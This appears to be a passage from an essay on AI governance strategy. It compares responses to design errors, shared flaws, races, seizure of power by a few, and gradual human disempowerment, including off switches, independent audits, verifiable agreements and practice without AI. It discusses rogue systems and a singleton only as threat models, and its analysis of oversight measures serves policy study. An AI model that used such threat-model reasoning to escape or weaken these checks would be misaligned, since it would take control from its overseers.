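| Design error | Outside tests, a working off switch, small steps | Holding rivals back to give the leader more time | Publishing weights so that anyone can look for faults |
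| Shared flaw | Research on which errors models share, simple controls without AI | One standard design with a very thorough audit | Funding developers who use different methods |
| Race | Agreements on precautions that inspectors can verify | Merging the leading projects | Spreading methods and computing power so nobody gets far ahead |
| Seizure of power by a few | Public rules, independent courts, several keyholders | Keeping the only powerful model under tight guard | Breaking up large owners of computing power |
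| Slow loss of influence | Reserved human roles, shared ownership, practice without AI | A central authority that limits automation everywhere | Freedom to leave any provider or system |

A year's head start would give a careful leader time to find design errors, but it would also leave a network without the near-equals it needs to restrain a rogue member. Publishing the weights would narrow that lead and let thousands of outsiders look for faults, but nobody could recall a faulty model from all the computers that had downloaded it.

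Auditing for shared flaws costs less when there is only one design to check. A $100 million audit budget could go entirely to one standard design or be split among fifty designs at $2 million each. But even a single system needs a checker that doesn't share its mistakes, and the most likely source is a developer that uses different methods. A government that chose the single-system route would therefore have some reason to keep a few rival developers in business, at least as inspectors.

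Merging the leading projects would remove their reason to cut corners, but the merged project would also be the one most likely to become a singleton. Sharing methods widely would keep power divided, but it would also narrow the front-runner's lead, which in the race model leaves less room for caution. An agreement that inspectors could verify would avoid this choice, because every team could slow down without losing its place. Goertzel's plan for an AGI that runs on ordinary computers would make such an agreement much harder to enforce.

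Tight security keeps a powerful model away from thieves and terrorists but leaves it in the hands of a few insiders. Breaking up the largest owners reduces the insiders' power but gives more people the chance to misuse what they hold. Letting inspectors from several countries examine the model without taking a copy would partly solve this. In a network, the market's operator is an equally tempting target, so the same inspectors and keyholders would be needed there.

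Tests of individual models do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A central authority could reserve some jobs, such as judge and army officer, for people in every country, and no country would fall behind by complying. In a competitive network, each country that kept human officials would pay for them while its rivals saved the money. But a network lets people move somewhere less automated, if such a place still exists.

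Practice at working without AI would help on both routes. A power company could have its engineers run the grid by hand one day a month. Competition would discourage this too, because the company would pay for the practice every month and benefit only if the AI failed or people had to switch it off. Regulators would probably have to require the practice while some engineers could still teach the others.
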